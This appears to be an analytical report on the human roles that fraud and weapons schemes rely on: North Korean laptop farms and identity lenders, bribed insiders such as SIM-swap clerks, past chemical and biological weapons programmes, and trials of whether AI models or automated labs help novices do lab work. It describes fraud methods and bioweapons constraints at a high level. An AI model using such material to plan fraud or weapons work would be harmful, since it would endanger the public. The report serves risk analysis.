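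Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped IT workers get jobs at 309 US companies using 68 stolen identities, and the scheme brought in more than US$17 million. Agents who searched her home in October 2023 seized over 90 laptops, each labelled with its company and identity. She had also shipped 49 devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She received the workers' wages in her own bank accounts and sent the money abroad, so she acted as a host, a courier and a money mule. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

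Chapman's clients also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success, whereas Vong gained access to government systems using his own passport. Two cases are weak evidence, but where checks are strict, someone who willingly lends their identity is probably more useful than a stolen identity.

Kejia Wang of New Jersey organised a larger group of hosts. He travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. He then supervised at least five Americans who kept hundreds of employers' computers in their homes. Wang and one of these hosts, Zhenxing Wang, set up shell companies to make the workers look like staff of real businesses and to receive their pay. The group used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at over 100 companies. One overseas conspirator also took export-controlled data from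 a California defence contractor, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026).

Court records also show that most of these people earned little. The table draws on those cases and on three others, reported in the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026) and *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026), and in The Record's *US soldier sentenced for helping North Korean IT workers*. The figure for Chapman's pay comes from Fortune (2025).

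| Intermediary | Role | Pay (US$) | Money the scheme took in (US$) | Share | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Host | 176,850 | Over 17 million | 1% | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | Manager and hosts | Nearly 700,000 | Over 5 million | 14% | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
| Erick Prince | Supplier of workers, host | 89,000 | 943,069 | 9% | 18 months |
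| Matthew Knoot | Host | 15,100 | Over 250,000 | 6% | 18 months |
| Alexander Travis | Identity lender, host | 51,397 | 193,265 | 27% | 12 months |
| Jason Salazar | Identity lender, host | 4,500 | 409,876 | 1% | Probation |
| Audricus Phagnasay | Identity lender, host | 3,450 | 681,926 | 0.5% | Probation |

These shares are rough estimates, because prosecutors often give minimum figures and the money in Prince's case passed through a scheme with other facilitators. Even so, ten companies hired workers under Phagnasay's name, and he made less than US$350 per company.

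If hosts and lenders were scarce, they should have been able to demand more, but many may not have known what their help was worth. The FBI warns that North Korean workers seek out Americans in financial trouble who are likely to do as asked without question. The workers also deceive some recruits with cover stories, such as claiming to be refugees from the war in Ukraine. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told the New York Times that the work looks like easy money at first, and that hosts are "in too deep" by the time the demands grow (Volz, *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, 2026). Some recruits then face threats of violence if they try to stop.

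### Which of the three roles has AI removed?

AI has removed none of them entirely, but it has made the overseas worker's job much easier.

Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (the company's name for one group of these workers) reports that since 2024 they have used AI to replace the photographs in stolen identity documents and to make their own photographs look more professional. A later Microsoft report, covered in IT Pro's *Is your new hire an AI clone?*, found North Korean groups using voice-changing software to disguise their accents in remote interviews. CyberScoop adds that the workers sometimes reused one AI-generated photograph for several invented people, and kept using AI to communicate once hired.

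In 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large US technology companies. These workers used to need years of training, which limited how many North Korea could send. Anthropic thinks AI has removed that limit, because people who could barely code or write professional English were passing technical interviews and keeping the jobs.

Other evidence suggests that skilled people still matter. The Record reports on internal documents, obtained by researchers at Flare and IBM, that describe the workers as graduates of prestigious universities who go through a demanding selection process. The two accounts may describe different workers. The FBI reports that North Koreans increasingly get a job and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. They also hire freelancers to fill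 in job applications by hand and attend interviews.

If AI could do the whole job cheaply, the North Koreans would have little reason to pay a freelancer. The FBI's Brett Leatherman told the New York Times that subcontractors also help hide North Korea's involvement. Whatever the reason, the North Koreans were replacing the person in this role as well as automating parts of it.

AI has made identity lenders less necessary for some tasks but not others. A worker who can use AI to put his own face on a stolen document no longer needs its owner to sit the interview. But some employers also require fingerprints or a drug test sample, which someone has to provide in person. Between 2019 and 2022, before or just after ChatGPT's release, Travis and Salazar both turned up for drug tests on behalf of the workers using their names. The FBI's October 2026 list of paid tasks still includes urine tests,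 fingerprinting and appearing on camera.

None of these sources describes AI replacing any part of the host's job. Somebody has to be at the address when the laptop arrives. CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), argues that laptop farms solve physical, financial and legal problems that the North Korean workers can't easily overcome from abroad. CrowdStrike sells protection against these workers, but their behaviour supports its view. The FBI says they rely on paid helpers more than before, partly to evade better detection and partly to hold more jobs at once.

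### How easy is it to replace a host?

In September 2026 FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices. That is fewer than five devices per address, compared with over 90 laptops in Chapman's home. The FBI says the workers have moved to more farms with fewer laptops in each so that they lose less when one is shut down. At five per home, 90 laptops would need 18 hosts instead of one. Police pressure has therefore increased the number of people the scheme needs, much as account closures by banks increase the number of mules needed.

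North Korean IT workers seem able to find hosts for their laptops. *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* (iTnews, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike was identifying about two new cases a day that same month, and that researchers expected the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived. Agents arrested none of the Texas hosts but warned them that they could face charges if they continued. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) notes that US authorities had already raided nearly 30 farms in 16 states in 2025. The raids may have found only a small part of a larger network, so the number of farms raided can't show whether recruitment is getting harder.

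Local managers may be harder to replace than hosts. Kejia Wang knew one of the overseas conspirators from school, travelled to meet them and ran the American side for them. Few people have such connections. But the workers also advertise for hosts on ordinary job sites, so they don't always need a manager.

The host's role is therefore hard to automate, but most hosts are easy to replace. Hosts would become a bottleneck if police closed farms faster than the workers could open new ones, or if many more Americans recognised the offer as illicit.

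### Bribed insiders

North Korean workers become insiders by getting hired. Criminals can also bribe an existing employee, and the size of the bribe depends on what that person's access is worth.

*Customer support staff* can look up personal data. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support contractors to copy customers' records. The stolen data included names, addresses and images of identity documents, but no passwords. The criminals wanted it to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. Customers who sued the outsourcing company TaskUs alleged that one of its workers received US$200 for each record she photographed.

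The thieves demanded US$20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It dismissed the contractors it had caught and estimated that the breach would cost it between US$180 million and US$400 million. The breach affected about 69,000 customers, and a few poorly paid workers had supplied the contact lists for this large fraud.

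Phone company staff can move a customer's number to a new SIM card. In a **SIM swap**, a criminal has a victim's number moved to the criminal's own phone and then receives the security codes that banks and other services send by text. Jonathan Katz, a former phone-shop manager from New Jersey, pleaded guilty in 2024 to swapping numbers for US$1,000 in bitcoin each. A few weeks later, staff at T-Mobile and Verizon reported text messages from strangers offering US$300 a swap. These mass messages suggest that the senders didn't need a particular employee, because many could do the swap.

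Ordinary office staff can let an attacker into a company's network. Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, wrote in September 2025 that someone claiming to represent the ransomware group Medusa had offered him 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his work laptop. The contact later raised this to 25 percent and offered to deposit half a bitcoin, then worth about US$55,000, on a criminal forum to show that the gang would pay.

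Tidy consulted his editors and stalled. His phone then filled with requests to approve a password reset on his BBC account. He approved none of them, and the BBC cut him off from its systems as a precaution. The gang had apparently mistaken a reporter for someone with privileged access, and when the bribe failed, it tried to get the same access by wearing him down. No one reported AI playing a part in the Coinbase, Katz or Tidy cases.

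### When is an insider unnecessary?

Attackers often get an employee's access without the employee's agreement. They can buy stolen logins or use a flaw in a company's software to get in without a login. Either is usually less risky than approaching a stranger who may call the police.

North Korean hackers stole more than US$400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months, or roughly US$270 million a year, by deceiving employees. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes how the hackers take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a fake video meeting. There they play real webcam footage of earlier victims, so that the target sees a familiar face, and persuade the target to install malware. The malware gives them the next account and the next recording.

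Those hackers needed real people's accounts and faces, but they didn't need to pay or persuade the owners to take part in a crime. Each victim unknowingly gave them the access they used to attack the next. By comparison, Fortune puts the proceeds of the remote-worker scheme at up to US$600 million a year. North Korea uses both methods, so hacking has evidently not replaced hosts and identity lenders.

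AI that searches for software flaws around the clock, as it did for one group Anthropic investigated, should further reduce the demand for bribed insiders. The effect could be smaller if defenders use similar tools to find and fix the flaws first. An insider who uses a legitimate login may also still attract less attention than a break-in.

Finding software flaws helps an attacker much less when the attack requires a legal identity. Exploiting a flaw in the Virginia company's software would not have given the man in Shenyang a US passport. A hacker could perhaps add a false employee to one company's records, but the North Korean scheme depends on workers getting hired by hundreds of companies and drawing salaries for months. An AI system acting on its own would face the same identity checks.

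Stronger authentication could instead increase demand for insiders, because a stolen password is less useful when each login also needs a code or a physical key. SIM swapping is the clearest example. Phone shop clerks were of little use to bank thieves until banks began texting security codes to customers, after which a clerk's access was worth US$1,000 a swap. When a service replaces texted codes with an app or a physical key, the clerk becomes useless again, and the attacker has to find another way past the check.

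An attacker might get past authentication by bribing an employee, but could also use malware on a computer where the employee has already logged in. Stronger authentication therefore won't necessarily create more corrupt insiders. The best evidence that tighter checks increase the demand for people comes from hiring. As employers got better at spotting North Korean applicants, the FBI saw the North Korean workers pay more Americans to do more tasks in person.

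## Whom did past chemical and biological weapons programmes depend on?

North Korea's remote workers pay Americans mainly for their names and addresses. Someone making a chemical or biological weapon may also need another person's name to buy things without attracting attention, but somebody then has to do dangerous laboratory work correctly. Four cases give some idea of who was essential to such efforts: a Japanese cult, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, a Dutch trader who supplied Iraq, and the Islamic State.

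### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and became a cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Between 1990 and 1993 it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without harming anyone. It released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the two attacks killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

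Both efforts had the same leader, money and secrecy, so the contrast between them is evidence about the people each one needed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about the biological work before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the weapons that had killed people.

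Aum Shinrikyo drew its skilled labour from a very small circle. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's leaders did most of the technical work themselves. They had trained in physics, medicine, virology and chemistry, and one of them acted as purchasing agent. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the number of insiders who personally committed the crimes at roughly a dozen. Many ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the work was for.

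That circle was good enough to make chemical weapons. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said when he presented the study that an appropriately trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult also easily obtained what its chemists needed.

Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Both agents Aum seriously pursued come from bacteria, which he had not been trained to handle. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either. A sympathiser apparently gave it access to anthrax, but the cult received a vaccine strain.

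Japan had many bacteriologists, but Aum needed one who would join a murder plot and keep it secret, so it looked among its own followers. Danzig and colleagues conclude that secrecy protected the programme but deprived it of skills it needed.

Repeated attempts did not solve the problem, because the same inexperienced people made them. Asahara had no reliable way to find out what was wrong, since his lieutenants exaggerated their projects' progress to win his favour. Bleek also argues that the failure had more than one sufficient cause, so even with a better strain the cult would have failed at a later step.

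### Aum's front companies

Aum handled its buying better. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) lists as members the cult's lawyer, the head of its Taiwan affiliate and a man who ran two affiliated companies. The cult opened a New York office in 1987, which tried to obtain advanced equipment and computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*. A 2001 Los Angeles Times report adds that contacts in the United States also recruited members and raised money.

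Aum's buyers were believers, so the cult did not have to trust outsiders with its purpose or pay them to keep it secret. It could do this because, unlike a lone plotter, it had thousands of members and owned legitimate businesses whose purchases would look ordinary.

However, a company's records remain after the sale. Japanese police traced purchases to an Aum front company within a month of the Matsumoto attack, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. The front company had hidden the cult from its suppliers, but investigators working backwards from the attack could still find the connection. The police did not act in time to prevent the subway attack, about nine months after Matsumoto. CNAS's summary of the study calls their pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax".

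### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent much of his career working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case was never tried. Investigators had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid a settlement.

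If the FBI was right, Ivins was both the principal and the insider, and he filled nearly every other role as well. The Army lawfully supplied him with the material he worked on, so he needed no procurement agent, and his decades of practice meant he needed no lab contractor. The Army also already trusted him, so he had no gatekeeper to persuade. His job gave him the access, skill and legal identity that Aum had to assemble from several people.

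He would still have needed somebody to deliver the letters. Postal workers did that without knowing what they were carrying, and two of those who died worked at a mail-sorting centre in Washington. The sender did not have to find or recruit the postal workers, because they handled the letters as ordinary mail.

The case against Ivins is weaker than this account suggests. The FBI relied partly on genetic similarities between the anthrax in the letters and the anthrax in a flask in his care. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the committee reviewing this work found that the scientific evidence could not settle where the anthrax came from. KPBS (2011) likewise reported that the science alone is not enough to prove that Ivins was the perpetrator. The committee did not clear him, and the FBI also had other evidence,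 such as the hours he kept in the laboratory. But anyone who cites the letters as proof of what a single insider can do is relying on an attribution that no court has tested.

Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the sender must have obtained a dangerous strain and known how to handle it, and so was most likely someone with experience in a well-equipped laboratory. It is less certain that this person worked alone.

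### Frans van Anraat

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq raw materials that it used to make poison gas in the 1980s. He acted as a procurement agent for a government that had its own chemists, factories and army.

In 2005, a court in The Hague convicted Van Anraat of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007. According to *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, the judges found that he knew the weapons could and would be used against Iraq's enemies. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but cut the sentence by six months because he had waited so long for trial.

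JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports that he was still Iraq's sole supplier of one raw material after the 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which killed about 5,000 people. The Supreme Court treated this as evidence of his intent. If he was the only supplier left, he had probably also become hard to replace, since a trader who took over his business after Halabja could no longer claim not to know what the chemicals were for.

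Even if Van Anraat was the sole supplier, Iraq might have replaced him. Its government had money and several years in which to find another supplier or make the material itself, and nobody can observe what it would have done without him. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reports that the presiding judge at the first trial said Van Anraat could not defend himself by arguing that the attacks would have happened without his contribution. That is a sound rule for assigning guilt, because otherwise every supplier in a competitive trade could escape by pointing to the others, but it leaves open whether stopping him would have prevented the gas attacks.

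Iraq was fighting a long war and wanted a steady flow of weapons, so it was more like the phishing gang in the capacity model than a single plot. In that situation, one supplier can limit output until the buyer finds another. Aum's chemists wanted only enough for a few attacks and faced no comparable limit.

### The Islamic State's scientists

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, had an advantage over Aum in recruiting specialists because it governed the place where they lived.

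Suleiman al-Afari was a 49-year-old geologist at Iraq's Ministry of Industry and Minerals when Islamic State took over his office. *Iraqi Scientist Says He Helped Islamic State Make Chemical Weapons* (Warrick, 2019) describes how the group's fighters were going through the city's government departments and pressing the remaining staff into service. Al-Afari hoped only to keep his job, but the group offered him a post in its weapons programme. He later told the Washington Post that he had supervised a production line for mustard gas. American troops captured him in 2016.

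Al-Afari's background is in dispute. When his capture became public, two Iraqi officials told reporters that he had been a chemical and biological weapons expert under Saddam Hussein (The Washington Times, 2016). Warrick describes him as a geologist, in which case the group presumably put him in charge of a production line because he could run one or because nobody better was available.

The group also sought out people with more relevant training. In 2014 its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, recruited al-Sabawi to build up a chemical arsenal, with a laboratory and professional staff, according to Washington Post reporting recounted by Burrow (2022). Al-Sabawi had worked on chemical weapons under Saddam. A follower called Ahmed, with a doctorate in medicinal chemistry, told HSToday that the group "was looking for scientists" and that he wanted a chance to use his knowledge. HSToday could not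 confirm all of his claims. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites an Iraqi politician as saying that the group had also brought in experts from Chechnya and Southeast Asia.

Ahmed was, by his own account, a willing recruit, whereas al-Afari received his offer from armed men who controlled his city and his salary. Al-Afari evidently knew what he was making, but he may have been coerced.

Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* notes that the Islamic State was the only non-state group to have both produced a banned chemical agent and fired it in projectiles. However, samples from one attack contained only a low concentration of mustard agent, and an unnamed US defence official told The Washington Times that the group's gas could maim but was not strong enough to kill.

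An American air strike killed al-Sabawi in January 2015, but the attacks continued. *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* (Rozei, 2024) reports that in 2024, investigators from the international chemical weapons watchdog found reasonable grounds to believe that the Islamic State had carried out a mustard gas attack in the Syrian district of Marea in September 2015. Others could evidently continue the simpler work, unless the group was using up what he had already made. Burrow writes that al-Sabawi had also planned deadlier and more complex weapons. Nobody has shown that the group ever used one. His death may be the reason, but so may the air strikes on the programme and the loss of territory that followed.

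### Tacit knowledge

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is an example of **tacit knowledge**, skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, observed that we know more than we can tell. A cook who can tell by touch that dough is ready may be unable to write a recipe that lets a beginner do the same.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, applied the idea to weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied the American and Soviet programmes, partly by interviewing people who had worked in them, and concluded that materials, equipment and even scientists did not guarantee a working weapon, and that how managers organised the scientists mattered as much.

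In her account, the knowledge belongs to teams more than to individuals. One person notices when a culture looks wrong, another knows which piece of equipment tends to cause the problem, and perhaps neither has written this down. A team loses this knowledge when people leave, managers reorganise the team or work stops. The Americans kept people at one main site for more than 25 years and encouraged specialists in different fields to work together. Soviet managers divided their much larger programme into compartments to keep it secret, which made it harder for one institute to learn from another. When they built a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, they had to send experienced staff because documents alone were not enough.

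Aum fits this picture in its interruptions as well as its choice of Endo. In 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it wrongly expected a raid. It resumed its biological work in 1992 with a different agent. If skill builds up through continuous practice, a programme that keeps stopping out of fear loses practice as well as the people its secrecy prevents it from recruiting.

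Others argue that this history is becoming out of date. Rob Carlson, a physicist who moved into biotechnology, wrote in *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies* (2003) that automated instruments were taking over laboratory tasks once reserved for researchers with doctorates. Companies also sell kits that reduce a delicate procedure to a short list of steps, so the manufacturer supplies much of the skill the user once needed. On this view, a technology depends on tacit knowledge only for a time. Most photographers, for example, no longer need to know how to develop film.

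Both sides can be right about different steps. Kits work well for routine tasks that many customers perform, and manufacturers have no reason to make them for the parts of a weapons programme that nobody else performs. A beginner also can't learn from a kit why an experiment has failed, which is when experience matters most. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied states that wanted reliable weapons in military quantities. Someone content to do far less harm could skip some of the work that required large teams, and the anthrax letters, if Ivins sent them, came from one man.

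Ivins's case doesn't refute her argument, though, because he had spent his career inside the kind of institution she describes, with colleagues, equipment and uninterrupted practice. An insider like him takes away knowledge that a team took years to acquire. The two sides disagree about how much of that knowledge someone without such a career could now buy or look up. Evidence from the American and Soviet programmes can't show this, since both ended before such help existed. Trials of AI help in the laboratory and the growth of contract laboratories are more relevant evidence.

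### Procurement, skilled hands and insiders

| Effort | Who obtained the materials | Who did the skilled work | Most likely constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, chemical | Members, through front companies | Members with scientific training | Interruptions, partly from fear of the police |
| Aum, biological | Members and a sympathiser | A virologist without experience of bacteria | Skilled hands |
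| Anthrax letters, on the FBI's account | The sender, through his job | The sender | None of the roles |
| Iraq | Outside traders, including van Anraat | State employees | Procurement |
| Islamic State | The group, in territory it controlled | Recruits and conscripted officials | Skilled hands, for anything beyond simple agents |

Chemical weapons programmes varied in how much they depended on procurement and on skill. Danzig's comparison supports the view that biological weapons depend on skill, because Aum's members could do the chemistry but not the biology. Aum's chemists had little trouble with supplies, while Iraq's chemical weapons programme seems to have relied on one trader. Scale explains that difference better than the type of weapon does. The Islamic State's chemical programme apparently ran short of skill once it tried to make more advanced agents than mustard gas.

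An insider who already has lawful access and the right experience doesn't need a buyer or a technician, which makes such a person valuable to a plot. But these insiders are very hard to find, and an outside principal would have to identify one among a small number of specialists and then persuade them to commit mass murder. In the FBI's theory of the 2001 anthrax letters, this difficulty didn't arise because the insider had the idea himself.

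### How much can four cases show?

Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. Any general claim about bioterrorism therefore rests on one group that failed and one sender who may have been misidentified. The *CBRN Annotated Bib*, an older literature survey, notes that experts have drawn opposite conclusions from Aum. Some conclude that such attacks are very hard, since Aum struggled despite having so many resources. Bleek thinks Aum failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult, so a more careful group might do better.

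Predictions based on so few cases have been poor. After Aum's attacks, several American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). By the time the review appeared, those deadlines had passed without such an attack.

Secrecy makes even the known cases hard to interpret. Researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center read more than 80 issues of the Islamic State's publications and found no mention of chemical weapons in those published around the time of 16 chemical incidents. Much of what outsiders know about the group's staff comes from prisoners and anonymous officials. Aum's members were describing events from nearly 20 years earlier, some while awaiting execution, and had reasons to play down their own part.

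The record also overrepresents plots that were discovered. The authorities did not notice Aum's attempts to spread botulinum toxin in 1990. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from an Aum building in 1993, the police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. If Aum had given up after its biological failures, historians might never have heard of them. Smaller groups have presumably tried and given up without anyone finding out, so the difficulty of finding skilled people may have stopped more plots than the record shows. The record also underrepresents plotters who were careful enough to stay hidden, whether or not they had what they needed.

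## Can contract labs, automated labs or AI advice replace skilled laboratory staff?

Aum Shinrikyo needed an experienced bacteriologist but could not look for one outside the cult without risking exposure. A group in that position today could try to hire a contract lab, rent an automated lab or have an AI system coach a beginner.

A **contract research organisation** uses its own staff and equipment to do experiments for paying clients. A **cloud laboratory** is an automated laboratory that clients run remotely by sending instructions to its machines. In a **self-driving laboratory**, software also reads the results and chooses the next experiment.

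Contract laboratories still use skilled people, but the client doesn't have to find them one by one. Robots could replace some of those people. With AI advice, people still do the lab work, but many more people might be able to do it.

### Can AI coach a beginner?

AI models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. According to METR (2026), in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

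The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave safety training but no technical instruction, and blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask anybody for help.

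Three of the trial's five tasks formed a "core sequence" that modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main measure.

| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
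| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by only one person on the main measure. Only the gap in the last row was statistically significant (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

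Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 percent. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

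The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it is poor evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

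The trial also left out much of what a real project would need. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The materials were in stock, so the trial did not test whether a beginner could get past a supplier's checks.

### Was the problem hands or information?

More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to depend on tacit knowledge from a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can partly replace a mentor by showing what healthy cells look like.

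Beginners did much worse at assembling DNA, a task for which the models often recommended the wrong materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. If this is right, bad information caused some of the failures, and better models could remove that obstacle without any improvement in beginners' manual skills.

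How far this would raise completion rates is uncertain. The models in the trial already appeared expert on written tests, so further improvement on paper may again lead to smaller gains in the lab. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the trial with a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

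No comparable bench trial of 2026 models appears to have reported results. The AI developer Reflection is in the early stages of wet-lab trials (trials with real materials at a bench), according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Before releasing its Beam model, the company ran a small trial in which novices wrote plans but didn't carry them out. Those using Beam scored lower than those using Kimi K3, a rival model. That comparison helps in judging whether Beam adds to the danger, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with having neither.

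### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies publish their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

**CB-1** concerns weapons that already exist. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, says a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

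To meet the **CB-2** threshold, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. An earlier version concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist.

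In terms of roles, CB-1 is about whether someone with modest training still needs a skilled helper, and CB-2 is about whether a well-funded team still needs its rarest expert.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later released Claude Sonnet 5.5, also treated as CB-1, with the same protections. Its hardest decision was about Mythos 5 in June 2026. The card, *Claude Fable 5*, places the model below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and says that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

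Anthropic also concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, notes that this finding depends heavily on evaluations run by people. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before either Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 was released.

The CB-1 label seems to conflict with the trial, in which beginners with AI did no better on the main measure. But the models are newer than those in the trial, and "significantly help" is a lower bar than "enable to finish". Anthropic also has to decide on protections before anyone can run an eight-week trial, so it has reason to err on the side of caution. The label is best read as a judgement that the risk is high enough to need safeguards. It doesn't show that an untrained person with Claude could do a technician's job.

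### What laboratory robots can do

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a self-driving laboratory. GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply without using living cells, Ginkgo's cloud laboratory carried them out, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next round. Their preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 40 percent lower cost per gram than the previous best and 27 percent more protein per litre.

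GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of the ingredients for a gram of protein fell from US$698 to US$422, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A technician could hardly have prepared that many mixtures by hand. But every mixture was a variation on one well-understood procedure, a machine could measure the results, and people still had to keep the laboratory running.

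Other systems have handled less repetitive work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a real experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote a procedure for joining pieces of DNA and ran it successfully on a liquid-handling robot. TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* describes a trial at Carnegie Mellon University in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 operated several instruments, judged its first result inadequate and ran a second experiment that met the target. Anthropic has released a software standard that lets Claude control different manufacturers' laboratory machines without separate programming for each.

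Robots are most useful when someone has already worked out the procedure and loaded the machine. Technicians still receive and prepare materials, restock and repair equipment, and deal with problems the procedure doesn't cover, and someone has to interpret failed experiments.

AI is still unreliable at choosing the next step in a research project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 points in real projects and asked each to choose what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria, which the researchers had based on what the laboratory decided. The sample is small, and an agent could choose differently from the laboratory without being wrong. The agents interpreted past experiments well and did better after a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had the knowledge but failed to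 use it.

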